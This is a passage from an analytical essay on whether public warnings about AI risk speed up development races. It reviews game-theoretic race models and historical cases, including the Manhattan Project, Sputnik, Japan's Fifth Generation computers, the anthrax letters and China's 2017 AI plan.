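or at full safety, if that formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both make the outcome more dangerous. A higher µ makes it safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Giving the teams more information can increase the danger, which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give a risk of disaster of zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. But public knowledge isn't always the worst case. If e and µ are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's.

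This result is easy to misapply to safety publicity, because the information in the model is about how capable each team is, which is closer to an announcement of an achievement than to a philosopher's warning. The model also doesn't cover when teams start. It assumes a fixed number of teams that are all already racing, one of which always builds AI. It can still illustrate what might happen if a warning brought in another competitor. When µ = 2, e = 1 and no team knows any team's capability, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from zero to one in three.

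Another limitation is that the team with the highest score always wins, although research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of two states through a quantity called decisiveness. The weaker state may well win when decisiveness is low, but when it is very high, even a tiny lead guarantees victory, as in the earlier model. Higher decisiveness usually means more danger, because cutting corners on safety then does more to improve a state's chance of winning.

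Their model also changes the conclusion about whether it is dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities. States that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back sharply on safety. In the case they plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is below that.

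Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples that fit this pattern. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", perhaps hoping that the United States would give up the contest. The Americans couldn't check the boast, feared they were behind, and built missiles faster. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons and didn't set off a race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their model, so they don't test it.

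One suggestion is that states will probably see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress or feel sure how to achieve it. If so, a warning that AGI is a few years away and needs only more computing power could make the people already building it less careful, even if it contains no information about any particular team. A warning focused on how little anyone understands would make them more careful.

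They also consider what happens if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, which seems likely when several companies are training powerful AI systems. Both sides then take even less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

### When the danger cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared catastrophe may not deter anyone once a race is under way. The paper compares being first to deploy AGI with being second. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D each side's loss in a catastrophe and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

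first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The difference is πV − I, which doesn't contain D, so making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change either side's reason to go first. The expected loss of 60 cancelled out in the earlier example for the same reason when the rival was going to build anyway. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which actors deploy despite expecting a net loss, and this range grows as D rises. The actor who joins a determined rival in the earlier example is in much the same position, choosing −70 over −84.

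A warning can encourage an actor to start if the actor thinks it would be more careful than its rival. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Suppose the actor in the example puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it wins and 20% if the rival does. The actor then gains 30.5 by starting against a determined rival, instead of 14. If a more frightening warning raises the harm from catastrophe from 1,000 to 10,000, the gain rises to 165.5. The people who take the warning most seriously then have the strongest reason to begin a counter-project, as long as they trust themselves to be more careful. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly about Google.

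Tan argues that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that might frighten everyone into caution, would likewise not slow the race unless it led to new rules, such as ones that penalize whoever deploys an unsafe system or require the winnings to be shared. Tan cites as evidence that competition between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of the dangers. Commercial success could explain that acceleration just as well.

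The argument relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that somebody always deploys AGI, as in Tan's payoffs, so neither side can hold back on condition that the other does. The second is that joining the race doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. If it does, the shared loss no longer cancels out, and its size affects the decision. In the earlier example, the actor facing a determined rival could tolerate its own entry raising the risk by 4.7 percentage points. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the limit would be only about 0.5 points.

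### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

Much of the argument for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, disputes this, arguing that superintelligence is so dangerous that a state would prefer to hold back if it could trust its rival to do the same. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, and it has the same two stable outcomes that the example has after the warning.

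Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and argue that racing is in nobody's interest. They begin with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. They then reduce the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing increases several dangers, including loss of control and nuclear war. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it.

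They also reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. A state with a small lead might not be able to dominate its rivals, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

With these changes alone, a state with any doubt about whether its rival will hold back would still race. Racing and holding back are both worth 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore need their further claim that a state that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race. They also note that extinction may be much worse than losing to a rival, which would make their case stronger than it is with these payoffs. But they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what, which is the situation Tan analyses.

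Their claim about rivals describes a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel threatened, and their response leaves everyone less safe. With Matthew Rendall, they apply the idea to superintelligence in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They think China is not obviously racing, but that American belief in a race could push it into one. In the earlier example, an actor decides to start once its estimate of the chance that its rival will build rises from, say, 60% to 80%, whether or not the estimate is right.

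Some officials may also regard defeat as no better than extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that the Cold War attitude "better dead than Red" could return, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In the example, if a rival's win counted as a loss of 1,000, the same as a catastrophe, entering a race against a determined rival would still be the better choice until it raised the chance of catastrophe above about 94%.

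*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad a catastrophe has to be before states prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses may still win, and would do so safely. The paper measures the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to the benefit of a safe win.

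For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, the formulas give two thresholds. Above a C of about 1.6, each state will pause if the other does, and above about 8.9, it will pause even if the other races. Between those values, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a pause is harder to sustain when states are confident that superintelligence is feasible.

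In this model warnings can help, because anything that raises the perceived harm of a catastrophe brings a moratorium closer. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm has been rising since 2023, and cite open letters, opinion polls and government safety initiatives. But open letters and summits don't show whether a government thinks a catastrophe would be twice or ten times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The model also assumes that pausing removes all the risk, which makes pausing look attractive. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

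### When competitors can respond

Most of these models treat the race as a single decision, but companies and governments can change course when they see what others are doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after Amodei's call for a slowdown, models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. A disaster ends both firms' profits. The firms care only about those profits, so any concern for the public would make restraint easier.

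Suppose two firms start level with each other and with safety research, all-out development would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety can advance half as fast as AI. If the firms slow down to keep pace with safety, they give up half of that growth, or 10 percentage points a year. If racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, slowing down is better for both once that risk exceeds about 10%.

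Two rivals may race even when restraint would be better for both. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are possible. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high.

This differs from Tan's result because a rival in Fudenberg and Koh's model also fears losing its future profits, so a firm that slows down can expect a rival that gets far ahead to slow down too. The two models differ mainly in whether anything will make the rival stop. A warning that makes the danger more vivid helps if the rival can still be persuaded but otherwise does little.

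Pacing also depends on competitors being able to see each other's work. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when a company's unreleased AI systems take longer to become visible, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, neither firm may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. The same happens if the firms trust too little in each other's rationality.

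When firms can respond to one another, seeing a competitor slow down gives them a reason to do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to contradict this, since ignorance is safest in its model. But each team in that model chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't reward a rival for being careful.

### Stressing the shared loss

These models suggest that the wording of a warning matters as much as how alarming it is. Emphasizing how powerful AI will make its owner raises the value of the prize, and adding that a rival is close behind removes the main reason for staying out. In the example, the same actor would lose 46 by starting if it expected its rival to stay out, so persuading it that the rival can be stopped deters it more than making the catastrophe sound worse.

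A warning that stresses the shared loss works best when it also explains that racing adds to the danger. An actor told only that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe may conclude that it might as well build the AI itself. If it believes that joining the race would raise the chance to 25%, it has a reason to stay out even if its rival won't.

A warning can also deter a rival by making the prize look smaller. If the actor in the example gained only 40 by winning and lost only 40 by losing, it would not race even against a determined rival. A warning that nobody could control superintelligence shrinks the prize, because a company or country that can't control what it builds hasn't won anything. A warning that the wrong people might control it makes the prize look bigger, because it implies that the right people could.

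An advantage of a public warning over a private briefing is that each competitor knows the other has heard it. A government that has privately become convinced of the danger still doesn't know whether its rival is aware of it. But a competitor may hear a warning and not believe it. Roussel and colleagues describe a situation they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and a less capable rival sees a chance to overtake it. A warning that convinced only the most advanced and cautious developer could produce the same result.

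## Government programmes that began with an alarm

Game theory can suggest when an alarm ought to start a race, but this section is about how governments have reacted to past alarms. In four cases the records are good enough to check who raised the alarm, what the government spent before and after, and what else might explain the spending. The alarms concerned the atomic bomb, the Sputnik satellite, Japan's plan for intelligent computers, and the anthrax letters of 2001.

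### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions, in which each atomic nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others, years before anyone knew how to produce one. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard patented the idea in the 1930s, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in a few trusted countries. Britain's leading physicists were unreceptive because they disliked secrecy in science and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

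After chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, a process called fission, Szilard tried again. In February 1939 he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that they might need to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would send a cable if so. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's team reported in March that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia University. Fermi had first responded to the proposal of secrecy with "Nuts!", but he agreed to hold back their papers. Szilard's friends then won promises of cooperation from physicists in Britain and Washington and enlisted the editor of the main American physics journal.

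The French refused because they doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and because they wanted the credit, which would help them raise money for nuclear power. They had also probably read, in a mistaken press release, that a group in Washington had already announced their discovery. On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

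The French paper reported a measurement, and scientists in each country worked out the danger of a bomb themselves and told their governments privately. The case is an example of how announcing an achievement can start a race, but it gives little support to the idea that public warnings do. Withholding the paper might not have gained much time, since the Columbia group had already estimated about two neutrons per fission. The American physicist Ernest Lawrence later wrote that if the Germans had kept the discovery of fission itself secret, American researchers would have made it within a few weeks.

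### Einstein's letter and the MAUD report

After failing to keep the physics secret, Szilard tried to start a government programme. He drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project* quotes its warning that a single bomb carried by boat "might very well destroy the whole port". Einstein believed that Germany was supporting such research and urged the United States to do the same. The letter was private, and its warning concerned a rival as well as a danger.

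Scientists had already asked the US Army and Navy for research money, without success, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Einstein's letter was only slightly more successful. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, presented it to him on 11 October, and Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that met ten days later. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, records that the committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The first money, $6,000, came in February 1940.

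*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) explains that private foundations paid for most American atomic research in 1939 and 1940. In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that a bomb was unlikely before 1945, and a second review in July did not predict any immediate applications. Neither report gave Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, the evidence he wanted that the work would help in the war.

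The evidence came from Britain. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, rather than tons. The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to check the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that about ten kilograms would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October, almost exactly two years after Sachs had presented Einstein's letter. In November another American review put the cost of separating enough uranium at $50–100 million. The whole project eventually cost about $2 billion.

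The historian Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt had much effect on when the bomb was built. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and by early 1941 the uranium committee had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. Wellerstein thinks the push came from Britain. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History disagrees, saying there is "no doubt" that the letter was vital, because it led to the committee from which the later project grew.

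Wellerstein's case is stronger, though the letter had some effect. The early grants supported Fermi and Szilard's experiments with graphite and uranium. These became more important in 1941, when chemists at Berkeley showed that a reactor made from those materials could produce plutonium, which could also be used in a bomb. The letter may therefore have saved some months on the plutonium route. But the large budgets followed a report that gave a quantity, a method and a date. Pearl Harbor, two months after Bush's meeting, would also have increased military research whatever Einstein had written.

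The German threat turned out to be much smaller than Szilard feared. Gosling writes that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Allies confirmed only in 1944 that the threat was small, and the American project continued. By 1945 Szilard, who had helped to start that project but had no power to stop it, was worried about how the United States would use the bomb and was drafting a petition for fellow scientists to sign.

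### What secrecy kept and what it gave away

Szilard's campaign for secrecy eventually succeeded in the United States. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant ordinary graphite could be used in a reactor. The head of their group at Columbia persuaded an angry Fermi not to publish. German scientists later measured the same quantity wrongly and gave up on carbon. They relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Szilard also persuaded a Princeton physicist to hold back a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though its author didn't realise it.

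By the summer of 1940, American physicists were sending papers on fission to a committee of their colleagues, which decided what journals could print. The result was visible to the public, and a wartime item in TIME reported that scientific publications were censoring themselves and that the *Physical Review* had so little new research to print that it was coming out once a month instead of twice.

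Georgy Flyorov, the Soviet physicist who noticed that fission had vanished from Western journals, wrote to Stalin in April 1942 urging the Soviet Union to start work. Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, adds that Flyorov complained about an official who had ignored his earlier letters. Flyorov had inferred from the silence that other countries were working on something, but he could not learn from it how to do the work.

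It is uncertain whether his letter had any effect. Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, noted that Soviet intelligence had obtained the MAUD report and information about a German project. In an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (*David Holloway's Interview*, 2018), Holloway said that the report reached Moscow in October 1941 and nobody acted on it. German troops were advancing on the city, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Soviet intelligence officer recalled that Beria feared the enemy was trying to lure the country into wasting enormous resources.

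Stalin ordered a study of a uranium bomb in September 1942, but the project stayed small. As late as May 1945, its leaders were asking for only about 400 more people at the main laboratory. Spies had given Stalin detailed reports for almost four years, but he made the project a crash programme only in the two weeks after the Americans bombed Hiroshima. By 1951, more than 600,000 people were working on it in some capacity.

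The closest thing to safety publicity in this case was a May 1940 *New York Times* article about the energy in uranium and German interest in it. The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky received a cutting from his son, a historian at Yale, and pressed the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up a uranium commission, which it did in July. The article therefore helped to start the commission, but the commission had little money, Soviet physicists were already publishing on chain reactions, and most of the work stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941.

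Secrecy may have delayed Germany by years, because German physicists needed the missing number and got it wrong, but it did little to delay the Soviet Union, which had spies as well as Flyorov's inference. Estimates cited in Carnegie Quarterly suggest that even without the spies, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, only two or three years later than it did.

### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The rocket that launched it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. President Dwight Eisenhower tried to calm the public, saying that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". But Edward Teller, who had been an ally of Szilard's in 1939, compared the launch to Pearl Harbor, and Senator Lyndon Johnson opened hearings on American missiles and satellites in November.

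Congress acted quickly after the launch of Sputnik. The National Science Foundation's budget more than tripled in a year, from about $40 million to $134 million. A law signed in September 1958 provided roughly $1 billion over four years for education, including loans for students and equipment for teaching science. NASA opened less than a year after the launch. It spent $146 million in its first financial year and $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4% of all federal spending.

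Most of NASA's growth, however, followed a second alarm in 1961, when it was still spending only $744 million a year. In April the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed a few days later. In May, President John F. Kennedy promised a Moon landing.

Sputnik also came during a boom in research spending. Federal spending on research and development rose from about 0.7% of the American economy in 1953 to about 1.3% in 1957 and about 1.9% in 1964, according to the National Science Foundation. It therefore grew about as much in the four years before Sputnik as in the seven years after. The earlier growth included a crash programme to build long-range missiles. The United States had announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite. The Army had a suitable rocket ready when Sputnik went up, and put the first American satellite into orbit less than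 four months later. Even the reform of school science, which people often attribute to Sputnik, had begun in 1956, when physicists started writing a new high school course.

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) estimates how the space race affected American industry between 1947 and 1992. The effects of research money are hard to isolate because it tends to go to places that are already doing well. Kantor and Whalley therefore used the rivalry with the Soviet Union to identify research spending that came as a windfall. They found that manufacturing output, jobs and investment grew in space-related industries where NASA's contractors did research, and that these gains did not simply come at the expense of other places. The overall economic effects were modest.

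That counts against the belief that the space race drove American growth, but it doesn't show how much sooner the technology arrived. The Moon landing is better evidence on that question. Astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969, eight years after Kennedy's promise, and nobody has done so since 1972. Without the rivalry, it is hard to see why any country would have paid for the journey in the 1960s. An alarm can evidently bring forward a particular achievement by decades without making the whole economy more inventive.

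An alarm can also lead a government to create an institution that outlasts the fear. In February 1958 Eisenhower set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, later called DARPA, to prevent another surprise like Sputnik. In the 1960s the agency became the main funder of American AI research.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japanese officials and researchers told foreign experts about a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. The machines would reason logically, understand ordinary language and draw on large stores of knowledge, using many processors at once. The government opened a research institute for the project the following April.

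This is the closest precedent for the argument about AI publicity, because the alarm was about AI. But the people who raised it feared losing the industry to Japan, and their message was that a rival was building something valuable. Hardly anyone involved warned that the machines might be dangerous.

The best-known version of the alarm was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book by Edward Feigenbaum, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that knowledge would become the new source of national wealth and called for an American centre to develop the technology. Feigenbaum had a financial interest in the subject because he had co-founded two companies that sold AI software.

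The largest government response was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983 with plans to spend $600 million over five years and spent about $1 billion over ten. DARPA promised three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, a computerised assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. American companies had already agreed to form a joint research corporation, MCC. A retired admiral and former intelligence chief ran it from Austin.

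Britain responded with the Alvey programme, worth £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million. A critical official review had led Britain to cut back AI research in 1973, and Alvey now funded it again under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The European Community began its ESPRIT programme in 1984 with about 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for the first five years, half of it from industry.

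AIST's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* says that the Tokyo conference had a major impact on visiting government delegations, who concluded that Japan organised industrial research better and might come to lead the world in computers. It describes ESPRIT and Britain's Alvey programme as responses. A report on the project's success has a reason to credit the project with influence, but the timing of the British programme supports the claim. British officials returned from Tokyo in late 1981, and a committee began work in spring 1982 and recommended the programme that autumn.

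The book came out after the British committee had reported and after American companies had organised MCC, so it can't have prompted either effort. At most, it helped win support for programmes that officials and executives already wanted.

Some officials had wanted such programmes before the Tokyo conference. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, was bringing Europe's largest electronics companies together to plan joint research. In Washington, Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a larger programme, and the Japanese threat helped DARPA win Congress's support for it. Japan's Fifth Generation project wasn't the only worry. A January 1983 briefing in the files of the CIA (1983) listed it as one of three Japanese national computer projects, alongside one for high-speed computers with a budget of $200 million.

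According to one American paper from the period, which the Nautilus Institute (2012) later put online, the Japanese "may have done a great service" by focusing the world's attention on computing. People who wanted more research money could welcome the alarm.

Japan's project missed many of its goals. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that by October 1989 the project had veered away from advancing AI, although its computers impressed American experts. A newspaper story from the project's last days, reproduced by San José State University, put the cost at $400 million and reported that the government was offering to give away the software, even to foreigners.

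Public spending on Strategic Computing, Alvey and the first phase of ESPRIT came to roughly $1.9 billion at mid-1980s exchange rates, more than four times what Japan spent on the project that had provoked them. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the reaction, because the Western programmes also paid for chips, software tools and factory automation.

This money may have done little to speed up AI. In the 1980s most of it supported systems that followed rules written by human experts, an approach that proved too brittle for many of the promised uses. DARPA cut its AI spending sharply in 1987, after a new head of its computing office concluded that the field had promised too much. DARPA also paid for some work that mattered later, including a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that learned to steer a van in 1989. Today's leading systems are based on neural networks, which received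 only a small share of the money.

The disappointment may have slowed the field, because investors and agencies avoided AI for several years after the boom collapsed. It is therefore hard to say whether the alarm made modern AI arrive sooner. Governments had also partly copied their rival's mistaken judgement about which approach would work.

### The anthrax letters

One week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations. Letters to two senators followed in October. Five people died and seventeen fell ill. The attacker showed that a biological attack was possible and could close offices and sorting centres for months.

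New funding came within weeks. According to a count Ari Schuler published in *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, civilian biodefence spending grew from $414 million in 2001 to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005, about a third of which was for a new fund to buy vaccines and drugs. Annual spending on biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health grew from about $50 million to about $1.6 billion.

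The letters were only part of the reason biodefence spending rose so much. They arrived when Congress was approving large sums against terrorism of every kind, and officials had been preparing the case for biodefence for years. Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo, a defector's account of the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme and Cohen's bag of sugar had all drawn attention to the subject in the 1990s. Those warnings had already led to plans and modest budget increases before the attacks led to billions in spending.

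Scientists moved into the fields where funding was available. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining about the shift in research grants. Research on six rare diseases thought likely to be used as weapons had received 33 grants in the five years up to 2000 and 497 since then, while grants for basic work on common laboratory microbes had fallen by 41%. Health officials replied that the biodefence money had not displaced other research, because Congress had provided it on top of the ordinary budget. Both sides agreed that many more people were now working with dangerous germs.

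The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in October 2007 that the number of American BSL-4 laboratories, which are built for the deadliest pathogens, had grown from five before the 2001 attacks to fifteen, including some still being planned or built. It later found that the number of laboratories at the next level down, BSL-3, registered to handle dangerous agents had grown from about 400 in 2004 to over 1,300 in 2008. No agency was responsible for tracking the total number of laboratories or judging how many the country needed. The GAO pointed out that each laboratory carries some risk of an accident or theft, so building more of them raises the overall risk.

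The FBI gave this concern more weight when it concluded that the anthrax had come from inside the American defence programme. In 2008 it identified the attacker as Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, saying he had acted alone. The department suggested that he had feared his vaccine programme would be cancelled, and noted that the programme revived after the attacks.

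No court tested this account, and a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, though, the government had responded to an attack by one of its own biodefence scientists by training and equipping many more people to do similar work. Al-Qaeda's small anthrax programme, described in al-Zawahiri's memo, had nothing to do with the letters.

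The new laboratories also developed vaccines and treatments, and some studied natural outbreaks such as Ebola. A full assessment would weigh these benefits against the added risk, which nobody can measure well because serious accidents are rare.

### What moved governments to spend

The four cases contain five large increases in spending, counting the American and Soviet bomb projects separately.

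| Programme | What preceded the large budgets | Delay | What the feared rival had |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bomb | Einstein's letter, then the MAUD report | Over two years from the letter, months from the report | A small German research effort |
| Soviet bomb | Spies' reports, then Hiroshima | Almost four years from the first reports, two weeks from Hiroshima | A working bomb |
| US space programme | Sputnik, then the first man in orbit | Under a year to create NASA, nearly four to start the Moon project | A lead in large rockets |
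| Western computing programmes | Japan's conference in Tokyo | About two years | A project that missed many of its goals |
| US biodefence | The anthrax letters | Weeks to months | By the FBI's account, the attacker was an American scientist |

Governments acted fastest after someone had done what they feared, and more slowly on predictions and plans, even from well-informed people. The MAUD report is a partial exception, since nobody had built a bomb in 1941, but it gave Bush a detailed design from scientists he trusted. Alarms also seem to work best when people can use them to argue for funding plans they already have. In most of the cases, someone had a proposal ready when the alarm came. Lawrence had been pressing for faster uranium research, the Army had its rocket, Kahn had his plans for DARPA, and biodefence experts had spent years asking for a larger budget.

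Officials also tended to overestimate their rivals. Germany had no serious bomb project, and Japan did not take over the computer industry. The Soviet Union did lead in space, but after Sputnik many Americans also believed in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviets had more long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States had more. A mistaken belief about a rival can start a programme as effectively as a true one, and it may be harder to correct, because a rival that is behind has little reason to admit it.

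None of these programmes began because someone warned that a technology might escape its owners' control. In 1939, for example, physicists feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, and the obvious response was for the United States to build one.

### Alarms that started nothing

These cases are famous because large programmes followed, so they are a biased sample of alarms. Suppose experts raise 100 alarms about new technologies and five lead to government programmes. If historians remember all five but only three of the other 95, then five of the eight remembered alarms, or about 63%, will have led to a programme, compared with 5% of all alarms.

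Many early warnings about nuclear weapons failed to prompt government action. British physicists dismissed Szilard's warnings in 1935, and the American armed services gave no money to the scientists who approached them. In February 1941 the Soviet physicist Viktor Maslov appealed to the defence commissar for a military nuclear programme. The archivists' summary of *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) describes the appeal as a final attempt, made despite strong criticism from leading scientists in Moscow. Flyorov's early letters went unanswered, and the MAUD report changed minds in Washington but had no effect when it first reached Moscow. These appeals are known only because the bomb was later built and historians researched its origins. Nobody has the same reason to search the archives for warnings about weapons that never worked.

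People can also remember a famous warning better than a more influential one. Wellerstein points out that the American government inserted copies of Einstein's letter into many early copies of Smyth's report. Einstein was the most famous scientist in the world and a known pacifist, so his support made the bomb easier to justify. The British report that did more to start the project had no one as famous behind it.

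Histories of these programmes usually start with the programme and work back to the warning that prompted it. They therefore tend to miss warnings that held a technology back, because those left no programme to write about. A fairer test would take every warning that officials received over some period and trace what they did about each one.

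## How governments have responded to warnings about AI

Since 2016 governments have heard from scientists that AI is dangerous, from defence experts that a rival is catching up, and from companies that AI will make their countries rich. These messages often arrived together, so it can be hard to tell which one led a government to act. Checking dates helps, because a warning can't have caused a policy that officials had already adopted. Looking at what governments spent money on also helps.

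### China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, China's top player, in all three games. Less than two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan's goal was for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion.

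The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". The New York Times reported in 2017 that two professors who had advised the Chinese government described the effect of the 2016 match in much the same way. If they were right, a foreign company's achievement, rather than a warning that AI was dangerous, alarmed the officials. China already had an AI policy before the match. In July 2015 the State Council had made AI one of eleven priorities in "Internet Plus", its programme for modernising the economy. AlphaGo's victories therefore probably expanded an existing effort, as Sputnik did in America.

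Some analysts think the American government also influenced China's AI plan. In October 2016 the Obama White House published two reports, one on preparing for the future of AI and one on research strategy. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, argued in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese strategists followed American plans closely. The State Council's plan covers many of the same topics as the White House reports.

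By then warnings about superintelligence from Bostrom, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were famous. The White House had considered them and concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", since experts thought AGI was at least decades away. President Obama told *Wired* that he had advised his national security team not to worry yet about machines taking over the world. If Chinese planners learned anything from the reports, it was that the American government thought AI was important but did not consider the danger urgent.

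The Chinese plan called for laws, ethical rules and ways of assessing AI's safety by 2025. But it described AI as a new focus of international competition, and most of it was about research and industry. In 2018 the city of Tianjin alone announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan (about $16 billion), although Chinese local governments often announce more than they spend.

### Talk of a race

China's plan then alarmed Americans, including Musk, who forwarded an article about it to OpenAI's other founders. In 2018 Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In its final report, in 2021, the commission warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and asked for funding for non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. In 2022 Congress voted about $52 billion for the American chip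 industry, and the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Competition with China was a main argument for the chip money, and shortages during the pandemic also helped the case for it, but hardly anyone defended it as a response to the danger of AI.

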